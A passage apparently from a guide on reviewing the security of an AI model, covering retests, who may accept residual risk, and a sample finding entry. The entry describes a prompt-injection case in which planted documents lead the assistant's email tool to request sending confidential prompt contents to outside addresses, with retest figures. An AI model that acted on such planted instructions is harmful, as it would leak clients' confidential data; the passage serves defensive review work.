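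In Cyentia's survey, 57% of senior executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for repairs, but only 15% of practitioners agreed. This is another reason to insist on retests, because a manager's statement that a repair is finished is not enough to mark it complete.

### Accepting the residual risk

Only someone with authority over what could be lost can accept the residual risk. The IT manager could accept a short interruption to the inference server, but not the disclosure of salaries or a client's designs. The firm should check whether its contract requires the client's consent to any remaining risk to the designs. The reviewer describes the risk but never accepts it on the owner's behalf.

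Cobalt's *Remediate Findings* describes a simple procedure for accepting a risk. The owner selects a reason and can add details, other people with access to the test can see who accepted the risk, and the finding stays in the final report. An acceptance should also have an end date and a list of changes that would cancel it, because a risk that is tolerable when the application has one tool may not be tolerable when it has three.

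The owner can also refuse to accept the remaining risk. David C advises that a system whose security cannot tolerate that risk may not be a good use for a language model. The firm could then remove the email tool and keep the rest of the assistant.

If the firm adopts the compromise for Finding C, the entry might read:

> The mitigation of finding C is partial. The email tool now sends messages without approval only to the firm's own addresses. For any other address, an employee must first approve the message on a screen that shows the address and the full text. The reviewer retested the new build, listed in the annex, on the test copy on 3 December 2026. The tool refused all 24 direct requests to send to an outside address without approval, including those that used the copy fields. Nine of 60 further runs, which used three new planted documents, produced an approval request. The reviewer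 approved none of them, and no message reached the outside mailbox. The residual risk is that an employee approves an email caused by a planted document. One such email could disclose everything in the prompt, including passages from a client's confidential specification. The reviewer did not measure how often staff would approve such an email. The managing director accepted this risk on 4 December 2026, after the head of projects confirmed that the clients' contracts allow it. The acceptance ends on 4 June 2027, or earlier if the firm indexes incoming email, gives the assistant another tool or changes the approval screen.
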